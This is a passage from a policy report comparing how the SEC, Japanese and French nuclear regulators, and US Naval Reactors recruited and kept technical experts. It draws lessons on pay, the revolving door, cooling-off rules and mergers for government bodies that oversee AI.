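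The SEC had already tried a smaller remedy in 1992, when it began paying experienced lawyers and accountants about 10% above the normal scale. Attrition fell for a while, but from 1994 other federal staff received yearly rises tied to local pay. Staff on the special rates were not eligible for these rises, so their advantage gradually disappeared. The UK institute's technical allowance could lose its value in the same way if ministers raised ordinary salaries but not the allowance.

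### The pay law of 2002

In 1989, after a crisis among savings banks, Congress let several banking regulators set their own pay. By 2002 a second-year SEC lawyer could earn at most $72,000, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation could pay a similar lawyer $97,800. The Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act, signed in January 2002, let the SEC set its own pay too.

The SEC planned minimum pay rises of about 8% in Washington and 11% in New York, with more for experienced lawyers, accountants and examiners. It estimated the cost at $76 million for 2003, or about $24,000 for each full-time employee. The law allowed the rises but didn't fund them, and the president's 2003 budget request left out the cost. The SEC started the scheme with leftover funds from 2001, and employees received the first rises in August 2002.

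| Fiscal year | SEC attrition rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 13.8% | End of the stock market boom, normal pay scale |
| 2001 | 8.5% | Falling market, special pay for some specialists from March |
| 2002 | 6% | Falling market, higher pay from August |
| 2004 | 6.3% | Economic recovery, higher pay |
| 2005 | 7.5% | Economic recovery, higher pay |
| 2020 | 3.8% | Start of the pandemic |
| 2022 | 6.4% | Strong demand for workers |

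The figures for 2004 and 2005 come from *A Few Highlights of the SEC's 2005 Annual Report* (2005), and the last two from The Block's *Government report* (2022).

### How much the raise explains

The raise itself cannot explain most of the fall in staff departures between 2000 and 2002. More than two-thirds of that fall came in 2001, before Congress passed the pay law, and the raise arrived less than two months before the 2002 fiscal year ended. In its performance report for that year, the SEC credited the economy as well as pay, and said it was too soon to judge the new pay system. It also believed that some staff had stayed because they expected a raise, which is plausible but hard to check.

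The special pay of March 2001 is a better test, because it went only to experienced lawyers, accountants and examiners. Attrition in those three occupations fell from about 16% in 2000 to 9% in 2001. The SEC's plan doesn't give a rate for other staff, but the size of each group implies that theirs fell from about 10% to 7.6%. Attrition fell much more in the groups eligible for special pay, but their outside offers also depended most on the stock market, so the crash would have kept more of them in their jobs even without the extra money.

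The economy alone can have a large effect on resignations. The SEC was exempt from the normal pay scale from 2008 to 2012, yet its resignation rate changed sharply. GAO found that 3.8% of non-supervisory staff resigned in 2008 and only 1.5% in 2009, during the financial crisis. By 2012 the rate was back to 3.7%.

The best evidence that higher pay had a lasting effect is that attrition stayed low when the economy recovered. In 2005 it was still about half its 2000 level. But other things had changed too. After a series of corporate accounting scandals, Congress raised the SEC's budget by 39% in 2003, and the agency used much of the money to create more than 842 posts, according to GAO's *Some Progress Made on Strategic Human Capital Management* (2006). The SEC also let more people work from home. And the boom of the late 1990s was exceptional, so comparing with 2000 makes the fall in attrition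 look larger. Higher pay probably explains a good part of the long-run fall but rather little of the sudden drop in 2001.

The raise was an expensive way to prevent departures. Attrition of 6% instead of 13.8% means about 235 fewer departures a year in a staff of 3,000. Even if the raise caused the whole difference, each departure prevented cost about $320,000. Most of the money went to people who would have stayed anyway. Some of them may have worked harder or better, and the SEC may have attracted stronger applicants, but a raise limited to the hardest posts to fill would have cost much less. Even with higher pay, the SEC was still struggling to fill accounting posts in 2004.

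The SEC did this without matching Wall Street pay. It aimed only to match what other financial regulators paid, although few people were leaving for them. GAO found that, across all federal financial regulators, 86% of the 15,627 staff who moved or resigned over a period that included the 1990s left federal employment. No more than 8% went to another financial regulator in any year. Comparisons with the banking regulators gave Congress a politically acceptable pay target, but the raise probably worked by narrowing the gap with private employers.

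This is encouraging for AI oversight bodies, but they may face a much larger pay gap. Private employers paid SEC staff roughly twice their government salary, whereas a leading AI company may offer several times a government salary. A raise of 10% or 20% closes a useful part of the SEC's gap but would hardly narrow the gap with AI companies.

### Madoff and the limits of pay

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff confessed to an enormous Ponzi scheme, in which he had paid earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC had missed the fraud when it examined his firm in 2004 and 2005 and again when it investigated the firm in 2006, all after the agency's pay had risen and its attrition had fallen.

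In August 2009, the SEC's inspector general reported on the agency's failure to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud. He found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff's work, but concluded that the agency had received "more than ample information" to justify a thorough investigation (beSpacific, *Executive Summary, Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's*). That information included six detailed complaints (Posner, *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*).

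The inspector general described inexperienced teams who did not understand what they were examining. One team was all lawyers, and a member admitted that they knew little about trading in shares and options. The SEC never checked with an independent third party that Madoff's trades had taken place. Harry Markopolos, a fraud examiner who had warned the agency for years, told Congress that its examiners had no expertise in derivatives or quantitative finance (*SEC to set up specialised detection units*). Markopolos was an angry witness, but the inspector general's findings support much of what he said.

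The SEC raised the salaries of its lawyers and accountants and kept them, but higher pay did not change what they knew. The agency had hardly any staff who understood options trading, so its attrition rate could not have revealed the shortage. An AI oversight body could make the same mistake by keeping all its policy staff while employing nobody who can run a difficult test.

### Hiring people from the markets

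After the scandal the SEC set up five specialised enforcement units and looked for people with trading experience. Its New York office wanted "senior market specialists", some of them from hedge funds, according to InvestmentNews' *Wanted*. More than 700 hedge funds had closed in the previous year. George Canellos, who ran the office, said that so many out-of-work investment professionals created opportunities that had not always existed (Financial Planning's *SEC to Add 33 Staffers in New York Office*).

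The examinations office also recruited more industry veterans. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)*, its examiners began to verify routinely that clients' assets existed. In 2012 the office added a Quantitative Analytics Unit, which, according to Hedgeweek, employed people with doctorates and knowledge of trading.

These changes addressed the weakness that the Madoff case had exposed, though nobody knows how many frauds they have caught that the old teams would have missed. They also depended on luck, because the crisis that embarrassed the SEC had put the people it needed out of work. AI companies are still expanding, so an oversight body that missed a danger would have to recruit when salaries are highest.

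The SEC's management problems persisted after it hired new specialists. GAO's *Improving Personnel Management Is Critical for Agency's Effectiveness* (2013) reports low morale and distrust of managers more than a decade after the pay law. Only 30% of non-supervisory staff agreed that morale was generally high.

### Two theories of the revolving door

Officials hired from industry bring expertise, but they may want to go back. Economists disagree about how the prospect of an industry job affects an official's work.

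In one theory, often called rent-seeking or "quid pro quo", the official goes easy on companies that might hire her. She drops a difficult question or settles a case cheaply, and the company later rewards her with a job. They don't need an explicit deal if she expects companies to remember who gave them trouble.

The other theory, which economists call the "human capital" or "regulatory schooling" theory, treats regulatory work as training. Law firms and banks pay for people who understand the rules and can spot a weak case, so an ambitious official builds those skills and displays them by being tough. The theory covers the portable skills that Gailmard and Patty left out of their model. An official who learns such skills has a reason to work hard even without job security or influence, but she also has a reason to leave.

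Both theories predict that many officials will move to industry, so counting the moves, as with the FDA's cancer-drug reviewers, can't show which theory is right. Testing them requires looking at how officials behave before they leave, or at what companies gain by hiring them.

### Three tests from finance

deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, looked directly at behaviour. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness in three ways: the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher, which fits the human capital theory. There was some evidence of leniency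 in parts of the sample, including among lawyers based in Washington.

The study covers only cases that the SEC brought, so its data would not show a favour that a lawyer did for a future employer by never opening a case. The SEC also doesn't assign cases at random, so the best lawyers may have received the strongest cases and then the best job offers. Their toughness would then reflect their talent or the strength of their cases, and the prospect of a job might have had no effect.

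*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a large sample of online CVs to follow people in and out of federal and state banking regulators. More staff left for the private sector in booms, and regulators gained staff on balance in downturns. Periods of regulatory work had also become shorter over time, especially among more educated staff. When regulators in a state took more enforcement action, more people moved in both directions between regulators and private employers. If companies hired officials to reward leniency, fewer should have moved to industry when enforcement was tough, so Lucca, Seru and Trebbi preferred the schooling theory.

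However, CVs do not show how officials treated particular banks, so a minority could have done favours without changing the overall pattern. People who post their careers online may also be unusually interested in changing jobs. The finding about booms is more reliable, and it fits the SEC's own figures. It is also more worrying for AI oversight, because it implies that regulators lose the most staff when the industry is growing fastest and most needs watching.

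*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) compared American financial companies before and after they hired former regulators, and found that measures of the companies' risk fell after the hire. This suggests that the companies wanted help managing risk, which is a benign reason for hiring a former regulator. But a company may make such a hire because it has already decided to be more careful, in which case the hire did not cause the improvement. The study also can't show how the regulators treated these companies while they were still in government.

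Staff opinion is consistent with these studies. In its 2013 survey, GAO asked SEC staff whether colleagues who saw companies as future employers sometimes hampered investor protection. About 10% of non-supervisory staff and 6% of supervisors agreed, and no senior officer did. This isn't very strong evidence, because senior officers have the best outside prospects and were in effect answering a question about themselves.

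Evidence from outside finance is less reassuring. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners can hide leniency more easily than SEC lawyers can, because they make many small decisions that few people check. SEC lawyers also have more opportunity to display toughness, since they argue in open court against lawyers who might one day hire them.

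Testing an AI model is in some ways like examining a patent application. An evaluator decides how long to look for a weakness, and outsiders rarely learn what she chose not to try. Publishing methods and results would make her skill more visible to employers and her omissions easier to spot. The US centre lost both effects when it stopped publishing evaluations.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period restricts what officials may do for some time after they leave, and some restrictions are much stricter than others. American law permanently bars former officials from representing someone else before the government on a specific matter they handled personally. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Both rules let people take jobs in industry and limit only what they do there. A stricter rule from 2004 applies to senior bank examiners, who may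 not accept pay from a bank they recently supervised until a year after they leave.

Strict rules on later employment make it harder to recruit. Suppose an AI specialist who could earn $500,000 at a company takes a government job at $200,000 and may not work for any AI developer for a year after leaving. If she can earn only $200,000 elsewhere during that year, the rule costs her $300,000. Spread over three years of service, that is like cutting her government salary in half. Over six years, it is like cutting it by a quarter, so the rule discourages short stays most. A government could compensate her for the lost pay, but the money would go to people who had already left.

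Employment bans are also more restrictive in a small industry. A bank examiner barred from one bank can work for hundreds of others, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and an oversight body may test all of them. Even a narrow ban, covering only companies whose models a specialist has tested, could exclude her from most of her field.

There is little direct evidence on whether cooling-off periods improve regulation. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared public utility commissioners in American states with and without such laws. Commissioners under the laws were less likely to take private jobs afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) found little lasting effect on electricity prices. States that pass these laws may differ in other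 ways, and commissioners are political appointees whose careers are unlike an engineer's. Still, the results suggest that the laws reduce expertise and that their benefit is uncertain.

A sensible rule would limit former staff's influence over the regulator without stopping them from using their technical skills in industry. A ban on lobbying former colleagues addresses the concern that MPs raised about Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic, and it places almost no burden on a test engineer. An engineer who is negotiating a job with a company should immediately stop testing its models, which is also a small burden. A long ban on working in the industry is much harder to justify, because it would deter many applicants to prevent a kind of favour that the studies of financial regulators rarely found.

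### The departures of 2025

In fiscal year 2025 the SEC lost 871 people, or 18% of its staff, a higher rate than in its crisis of 2000 and for a different reason. According to GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026), 599 of them took early retirement, a payment to leave, or paid leave followed by resignation, all of which the Trump administration had encouraged as ways to shrink the government. The other 272 made up 5.5% of the staff, which is normal attrition for a year. The SEC told GAO that it had dismissed nobody in response to the administration's orders.

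| Part of the SEC | Staff at end of fiscal 2024 | Share who left in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment Management | 219 | 24% |
| Office of the Chief Accountant | 43 | 23% |
| Trading and Markets | 276 | 22% |
| Enforcement | 1,305 | 18% |
| Examinations | 1,079 | 14% |
| Economic and Risk Analysis | 191 | 12% |

Staff with 20 or more years' service were over-represented among those who accepted the offers, partly because they were more likely to qualify for early retirement. Investment Management lost expertise in writing rules and in the Investment Company Act of 1940, the main law on investment funds. The SEC's new priorities also exposed a shortage of staff who knew both rulemaking and cryptocurrency.

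GAO interviewed 61 employees in May and June 2025, and 33 said that departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them. One employee said that people who accepted paid leave left within seven days, with little time to pass on what they knew. A supervisor said that management had cut the team's target for reviewing company disclosures by 20%. GAO did not choose the 61 to represent the whole staff, so the proportions are only indicative.

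A hiring freeze that began at the start of fiscal year 2024 prevented the SEC from replacing most of the employees who left. By January 2026 it had about 4,000 employees, fewer than its average in any year since 2014. In December 2025 it submitted a plan listing positions it might fill.

The SEC was still a good employer. In 2024 it ranked fourth of 25 medium-sized agencies in the Partnership for Public Service's list of the best places to work in the federal government, up from 19th in 2012, and it still paid above the normal federal scale. Good pay had helped it compete with law firms and banks for staff, but did not protect it from losing them when the government paid them to leave.

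## Nuclear regulators in Japan and France: bringing outside experts into the regulator

The SEC lost expertise through resignations, but Japan's nuclear safety agency could lose it even if nobody resigned, because the civil service moved officials to new jobs every two or three years. The agency left much of its technical analysis to a separate expert organisation and to the power companies. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan replaced the agency and merged the expert organisation into its successor. France made a similar merger in 2025, although its outside experts were much stronger and no accident had forced the change.

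### Japan's system before 2011

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) approved plans for nuclear plants and checked the safety of existing ones. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) described NISA as independent in theory but strongly influenced by the ministry. NISA also monitored the safety of gas, mining and explosives, so an official's next job might not involve reactors.

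A private commission that investigated the Fukushima accident in 2012 called this the "2-3 year transfer problem". It wanted Japan to develop specialists who would spend their whole careers in safety regulation, according to a later review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022).

Rotation teaches officials how different parts of government work and gives them less time to become friendly with a company. But in a technical job, they spend much of each posting learning the work. If every official stays for exactly three years and arrivals are evenly spread, the average official has been in the job for 18 months. The SEC estimated that its recruits were at most 80% productive after two years. By that standard, an official on a three-year posting would work at that level only in the last year, and one on a two-year posting would leave on reaching it.

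The usual measures, attrition and length of service, would not show this loss. An agency that rotates its staff can have officials with 20 years' service, almost none of whom leave government, even though few have spent more than two years on reactor safety.

Specialists at the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) were supposed to fill the gap. JNES was a technical support organisation, a separate expert body that does a regulator's scientific and engineering analysis. Japan set it up in 2003 to inspect nuclear sites and analyse their safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Extra experts for Japanese regulator*. In April 2013 it had 401 permanent and 97 part-time staff, and its budget for that year was ¥20.1 billion, more than half that of the new regulator (NRA, 2014). Japan therefore had some specialists, but NISA's officials had to know what to ask them and decide what to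 do with the answers.

### What the parliamentary investigation found

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed its own commission to investigate the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The commission's July 2012 report called the accident man-made and said the industry had captured its regulators. It also linked this capture to a lack of expertise, because officials who knew less than the companies had trouble resisting their arguments. The commission wrote that the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), "had a large influence on the government regulatory agencies" (quoted in Okuyama 2022, *TEPCO and its governance*).

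Regulators had reason to go along with this because they, like the companies, wanted to avoid lawsuits that might discredit past rules and shut down existing reactors. Any strict new rule could make plants already running look unsafe.

Japan's rule on power cuts shows how its regulator depended on the industry. A reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down, and a "station blackout" is the loss of both mains power and the backup generators. Under the 1990 design guide, companies did not need to prepare for a long blackout, on the assumption that engineers would restore power quickly. In practice, plants had to cope for only 30 minutes. When an official working group reviewed the rule in the early 1990s, it asked power companies to help write the justification for keeping it. The group could have looked to the United States, which had adopted a stricter rule in 1988. At Fukushima,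 the tsunami flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment. The plant went without normal power for more than a week, and three reactors melted down.

NISA also relied on the industry to assess tsunami risk. In 2006 it told companies to check existing plants against a new earthquake guide, which also covered tsunamis that were very unlikely but plausible during a plant's lifetime. The companies did the calculations, and they had been using a method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers in February 2002, which assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would happen off Fukushima. The parliamentary commission criticised NISA for accepting this method even though power companies had been closely involved in producing it.

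Five months after the method appeared, the government's earthquake research body published a different view. It warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause a tsunami anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In spring 2008, a TEPCO contractor used this warning to calculate that waves could reach 15.7 metres. The plant stood 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO did not give NISA the figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

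### Whether more expertise would have helped

TEPCO had the expertise that NISA lacked but still failed to protect the plant, which is the best argument that Japan's real problem was a lack of will or independence rather than a lack of expertise. As Okuyama describes, the company's civil engineers accepted the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate and began studying a breakwater and a seawall. In July 2008 senior management decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers for more research and keep the old assumptions in the meantime. The engineers' manager later testified that he "lost heart". In 2009 his group proposed a team from several departments to work on the problem, but the company rejected that too.

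Most of this became public only during trials between 2017 and 2019, so the 2012 accident reports could not take it into account. In its 2012 report, TEPCO maintained that its employees "could not possibly have imagined" such a disaster.

A regulator inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power might have ignored its engineers, as FAA managers did when they overruled their own experts on the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

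The science was also less clear than it looks now. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* reports that seismologists disagreed about whether a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima, and that a government disaster council left this kind of earthquake out of its plans in 2006. TEPCO estimated a roughly one in 10,000 chance each year of a tsunami higher than the plant was designed to withstand, or about 0.4% over 40 years, and concluded that the risk was not high. Seismologists generally did not expect a magnitude 9 earthquake there like the one that struck in 2011, so the 2008 calculation came close to the actual wave height partly by luck.

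Even so, experts inside NISA could have run or commissioned the estimate years before TEPCO did. The government's earthquake warning had been public since 2002, and TEPCO's contractor produced its estimate within months of the company's decision to use the warning. TEPCO would have found it much harder to shelve an estimate that its regulator already had. An independent regulator without experts would still have had to ask TEPCO for the figure.

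### A new regulator

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012 and was independent of NISA's old ministry. It is led by five commissioners, whose first terms ranged from two to five years so that they would not all leave at once. One of the first commissioners was Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who had argued before the accident that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench.

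The NRA could also order companies to bring old plants up to new standards, and it could shut down plants that failed to comply. Before the accident, companies had largely been responsible for such upgrades themselves.

The law creating the NRA included a "no-return rule" to deal with rotation. Officials who moved to the NRA's secretariat could not go back to government jobs promoting nuclear power, though the law allowed exceptions for the first five years. The rule gave them less reason to please a former ministry and more reason to learn the subject. It probably also put off some ambitious officials, since a small regulator has fewer senior jobs than a large ministry.

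The rule did not stop people from moving between the NRA and industry. Fifteen years after the accident, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which campaigns against nuclear power, complained that the NRA was taking staff on loan from companies it regulated and placing them in its licensing department. Staff on loan have useful, current knowledge of nuclear plants, but they expect to return to their employers, which is a more direct conflict of interest than hoping for a job there one day.

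If CNIC's account is right, the NRA has stricter rules for outside advisers than for these borrowed staff. Under NRA rules from October 2012, an expert who helps review a plant must not have been an executive of the power company in the previous three years or have personally received ¥500,000 or more from it in a single year.

### Absorbing the support organisation

The NRA needed more specialists to oversee the clean-up at Fukushima and review applications to restart other reactors. On 1 March 2014 it took over JNES "to enhance the new agency's overall expertise", as the NRA put it. This added 384 staff, according to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014). By the end of the month the NRA had 1,025 people, 37% of whom had come from JNES.

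Few of the permanent specialists seem to have left because of the merger. JNES had 401 of them in April 2013, and the 384 who moved equal 96% of that number. The comparison is approximate because JNES may have hired replacements during the year, and it excludes the 97 part-time staff.

The NRA also opened a Human Resource Development Center to train its staff, because absorbing JNES was a one-time source of experts. World Nuclear News described many of the JNES staff as highly experienced. Their experience was a great advantage in 2014, but it also meant that the NRA would have to replace many of them as they retired.

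In January 2016 a team of foreign regulators organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the NRA's work. R&D World's *IAEA* (2016) reported that the team found regulation had improved since the accident but that inspections and staff competence still needed strengthening. The team's leader, the French regulator Philippe Jamet, criticised rules that kept inspectors from moving freely around a plant or reacting quickly to a problem (quoted in Claims Journal, 2016). Hiring more experts could not fix this on its own, because even an excellent inspector can do little if she can't go where she suspects a fault.

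The NRA accepted the criticism. It promised to increase the number and skills of its staff, planned new inspection laws that would take effect in 2020 and arranged to send five inspectors to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for training, according to Insurance Journal (2016).

In 2022 the NRA's departing chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, said that recruiting was still difficult, both for the NRA and across the nuclear industry (JAIF, an industry association, published his remarks). The supply of specialists had not grown, even though ten years of independence, new training and a rule against rotation had made the NRA a better place for them to work.

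### France's merger

France had separated expert analysis from regulatory decisions much more successfully than Japan. The Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), founded in 2001, did research and assessed safety questions. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), independent since 2006, asked for IRSN's opinion and then made the decision. A 2015 law also required IRSN to publish its opinions, so anyone could see when ASN had departed from them.

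On 1 January 2025 the French government merged ASN and IRSN into the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR), which took over all of ASN's work and almost all of IRSN's, according to ASNR (2026). The main reason, stated in the title of the law that created it, passed on 21 May 2024, was to meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. France planned to build new reactors and run old ones for longer, which would require more safety reviews. Ministers argued that a single authority could pool scarce skills and decide faster. The National Assembly had rejected an earlier version of the merger in 2023.

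| | Japan | France |
|---|---|---|
| Expert body founded | 2003 | 2001 |
| Merged with the regulator | March 2014 | January 2025 |
| Regulator's position before the merger | Independent for 18 months | Independent for 18 years |
| Staff after the merger | 1,025 | 2,085 |
| Share of staff from the expert body | 37% | Roughly three-quarters |
| Official aim | More expertise in the regulator | Readiness for new nuclear projects |

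ASNR's *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (2025) gives the French staff total and also lists 325 inspectors, 100 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and a budget of €380 million. The merger in France disrupted far more people than the one in Japan because the French experts far outnumbered the regulator's own staff, while the Japanese regulator took in a smaller group.

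### Objections and early results

French unions and scientists objected to the merger on principle. CGT, one of the country's largest union federations, argued in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. An appeal published by the French human rights league (LDH, 2024) warned that the public would trust the system less, and complained that the bill removed the legal duty to publish expert opinions.

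The appeal also predicted that staff would leave, because the merger confused and demoralised them at a time when other employers badly wanted their skills. It predicted that those who stayed would lose time to new procedures, a new structure and a shared computer system, just as the nuclear revival increased their work. Unions have an interest in opposing reorganisations, but both predictions were reasonable.

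ASNR has tried to address the objection about independence. According to its *ASN Annual report 2024*, the internal rules it adopted in January 2025 set out how expert assessment relates to decision-making. Before adopting them, ASNR consulted staff representatives and presented the rules to Parliament's science and technology office. It has since decided how it will publish expert opinions. These protections are useful, but an authority can usually change its own rules more easily than Parliament can change a law.

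There is little evidence on departures. A staff survey before the merger found concern about the reform but "no particular negative aspects", and management set up a support unit with occupational psychologists. A survey of current staff leaves out anyone who has already left, and people may answer cautiously when their employer asks. Parliament evidently thought that keeping specialists would be difficult, because the law also required ASNR to estimate by 1 July 2025 the staff and money it would need over five years, and to propose ways of keeping its jobs attractive (a hearing published by the Assemblée nationale quotes the provision).

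The merger clearly took up time. In early 2025 ASNR's president told Parliament that it was still working under transitional arrangements, although every employee had a post and the payroll worked (Assemblée nationale (2025)). According to ASNR, by the end of the first year it had a single budget, a single emergency centre and a joint body for staff representatives, but was still merging the two computer systems. In March 2026 its director general wrote that staff had kept up all their research, assessment and inspection work, and he particularly thanked support staff (ASNR (2026)). He had good reason to present the first year favourably. A fair test would compare how long safety reviews took before and after the merger, and check how many experienced analysts stayed.

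### Experts inside or at arm's length

Experts inside a regulator can explain a problem to decision-makers, notice when decision-makers have misunderstood it, and follow a company's evidence for years. In Gailmard and Patty's model, influence over decisions gives these experts a reason to learn the job. NISA could draw on several hundred experts at JNES, but its own officials stayed only briefly, which made it hard for the agency to use their expertise.

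Disagreements between a regulator and its experts are easier to see when the experts work in a separate organisation. If IRSN found a weakness and ASN accepted it anyway, IRSN's published opinion put pressure on ASN to explain why. In a merged body, a manager can settle the disagreement before anyone outside hears of it. A separate organisation can also protect long-term research, whereas a merged one may move researchers to urgent licensing work. The FDA similarly cut other staff to protect drug reviews.

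Separating experts from the regulator does not provide these benefits by itself. JNES and IRSN were both separate from the regulators they served, but IRSN had a legal duty to publish and advised an independent regulator. The AI Office's panel of outside experts is also separate from the Office, but its members work part-time.

The UK's AI Security Institute already resembles a technical support organisation, but unlike IRSN it has no regulator of frontier models to advise. If Britain creates such a regulator, it will have to choose whether to build it around the institute or keep the two separate.

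Staff size affects that choice. France could staff two organisations because it had around 2,000 people to divide between them. The US centre has perhaps 20 to 35. Splitting so few people would leave some subjects with one specialist or none, and whichever half made the decisions would soon depend on others to interpret the tests.

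## US Naval Reactors and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission: long careers and political cuts

Japan and France each had to merge a regulator with a separate body of nuclear experts. Naval Reactors, which designs and oversees the reactors that power US Navy ships, has kept its experts and its decision-making in one organization for more than 75 years. It is probably the strongest American example of a public body keeping its technical capacity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, also had a strong technical reputation, but it lost hundreds of experienced staff in 2025 and early 2026.

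### How Naval Reactors keeps its expertise

Naval Reactors is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, under a single director. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, founded it in the late 1940s and led it for more than 33 years. At the end of 2024, Naval Reactors operated 97 reactors, and 77 of the Navy's ships and submarines ran on nuclear power, according to its own account, the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

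The day after Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an executive order to preserve the arrangement. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) requires a director with technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion and sets an eight-year term. Congress later wrote the order into law, so a president can't revoke it alone. The current provision, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (U.S. Code, 2025), keeps the order in force "until changed by law".

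The secretaries of energy and the Navy can end the Naval Reactors director's term early if they both agree. Two directors in a row served eight years each between 1996 and 2012, but the next left after three. Even three years is long compared with the US AI testing centre, which lost two directors within four months in 2026.

Naval Reactors also chooses, trains and assigns its own people. Rickover recruited engineers who had studied reactors with him at Oak Ridge, others from the Navy and some of the best nuclear engineers straight from university. New officers spend 24 weeks in the classroom, then 24 weeks combining lessons with supervised work on a real reactor. They must qualify again when they join a ship and later pass a headquarters examination. More than 158,000 people have qualified as operators. Some return after their first tour at sea to teach new students.

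Two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, work only on naval propulsion and together have nearly 8,000 staff. Knolls also runs a prototype plant on land, where engineers can test a new design before it goes to sea. A private contractor manages the laboratories, and other companies make the components, so Naval Reactors relies heavily on industry. But unlike at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), headquarters engineers make all the major technical decisions themselves. They set the specifications and have representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors.

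Naval Reactors is responsible for each reactor from initial research to disposal. The reactor in a Virginia-class submarine should run for 33 years without refuelling, so Naval Reactors has to deal with the consequences of a poor design decision for decades. It also examines used fuel to improve later designs.

Naval Reactors offers its engineers job security and influence, the two conditions for expertise in Gailmard and Patty's model. Its headquarters is small, but its parent, the National Nuclear Security Administration, has a $25 billion annual budget, part of which pays for naval reactors.

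### Does the design explain the safety record?

US nuclear-powered ships have travelled more than 177 million miles, and their reactors have run for over 7,600 years in total. The ships can visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, which suggests that foreign governments trust them. But these figures don't count faults or near misses, or reflect the loss of two nuclear submarines with everyone on board, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968. Military secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how well Naval Reactors works.

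Several other conditions could explain Naval Reactors' success. It is part of the Navy and supplies it with reactors, so the people who approve a reactor want it to work and would share the blame for an accident. A civilian regulator, by contrast, oversees companies that may profit from weaker rules. Naval Reactors both designs and oversees reactors, a combination that would worry most nuclear regulators. In Japan, for example, the old safety agency was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power, which led to regulatory capture.

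Naval Reactors' military purpose also helps it win steady funding. Few employers outside the programme need someone who can design a submarine reactor, although its trained operators are in demand elsewhere. An AI evaluator's skills are worth far more to other employers.

The technology also changes slowly. Naval Reactors chose pressurised-water reactors in the 1950s and has used them in all its later warship designs. Its engineers have extended the life of a reactor core from about 62,000 miles to over a million, but what an engineer learned 20 years ago is still useful. Much of what an AI evaluator knew even two years ago is out of date, so long careers would preserve less useful technical knowledge in AI oversight. They would still help staff remember how a company had behaved.

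Naval Reactors has had all these advantages at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Military work alone doesn't protect staff from political decisions. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reports that Naval Reactors' parent agency lost 236 federal employees, or 11.9%, between early fiscal year 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. It lost nuclear engineers as well as administrators, mostly because people retired or resigned while the agency could hire very few replacements. The total doesn't show how many of them, if any, worked on naval reactors. The laboratories' staff work for a contractor, so a federal hiring freeze would not apply to them directly.

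A civilian regulator could copy some of the design:

| Feature of Naval Reactors | Could a civilian regulator adopt it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technically qualified director with an eight-year term | Yes, through a law | Ministers may keep the power to dismiss the director |
| Choosing its own engineers | Yes | It may need exemptions from civil service rules |
| In-house training | Yes | Companies can hire people once they have finished |
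| Dedicated laboratories | Yes, if it is large enough | They cost too much for a staff of 20 or 30 |
| Headquarters approval of major technical decisions | Partly | Approving everything would slow companies down and need many more staff |
| Responsibility for a product's whole life | Partly | The regulator doesn't own the product, though one team could follow it from development to withdrawal |

Training is the most promising option because it doesn't require the regulator to be a customer or to work in secret. It also creates specialists instead of competing for the few who already exist. But pay matters more after training than before it, because newly qualified specialists can earn more elsewhere.

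### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission before 2025

Congress created the NRC in the 1970s to separate nuclear regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. Five commissioners with fixed terms lead it. Fees from the companies it regulates cover most of its costs, although Congress still approves its spending each year. It is exempt from the federal government's standard competitive hiring system.

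The NRC ranked near the top of Bednar's capacity scores, and Japan sent inspectors to it for training after the Fukushima accident. According to the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), its annual attrition rate has usually been about 7% over the past 20 years. If everyone is equally likely to leave, about 80% of staff have at least three years' service.

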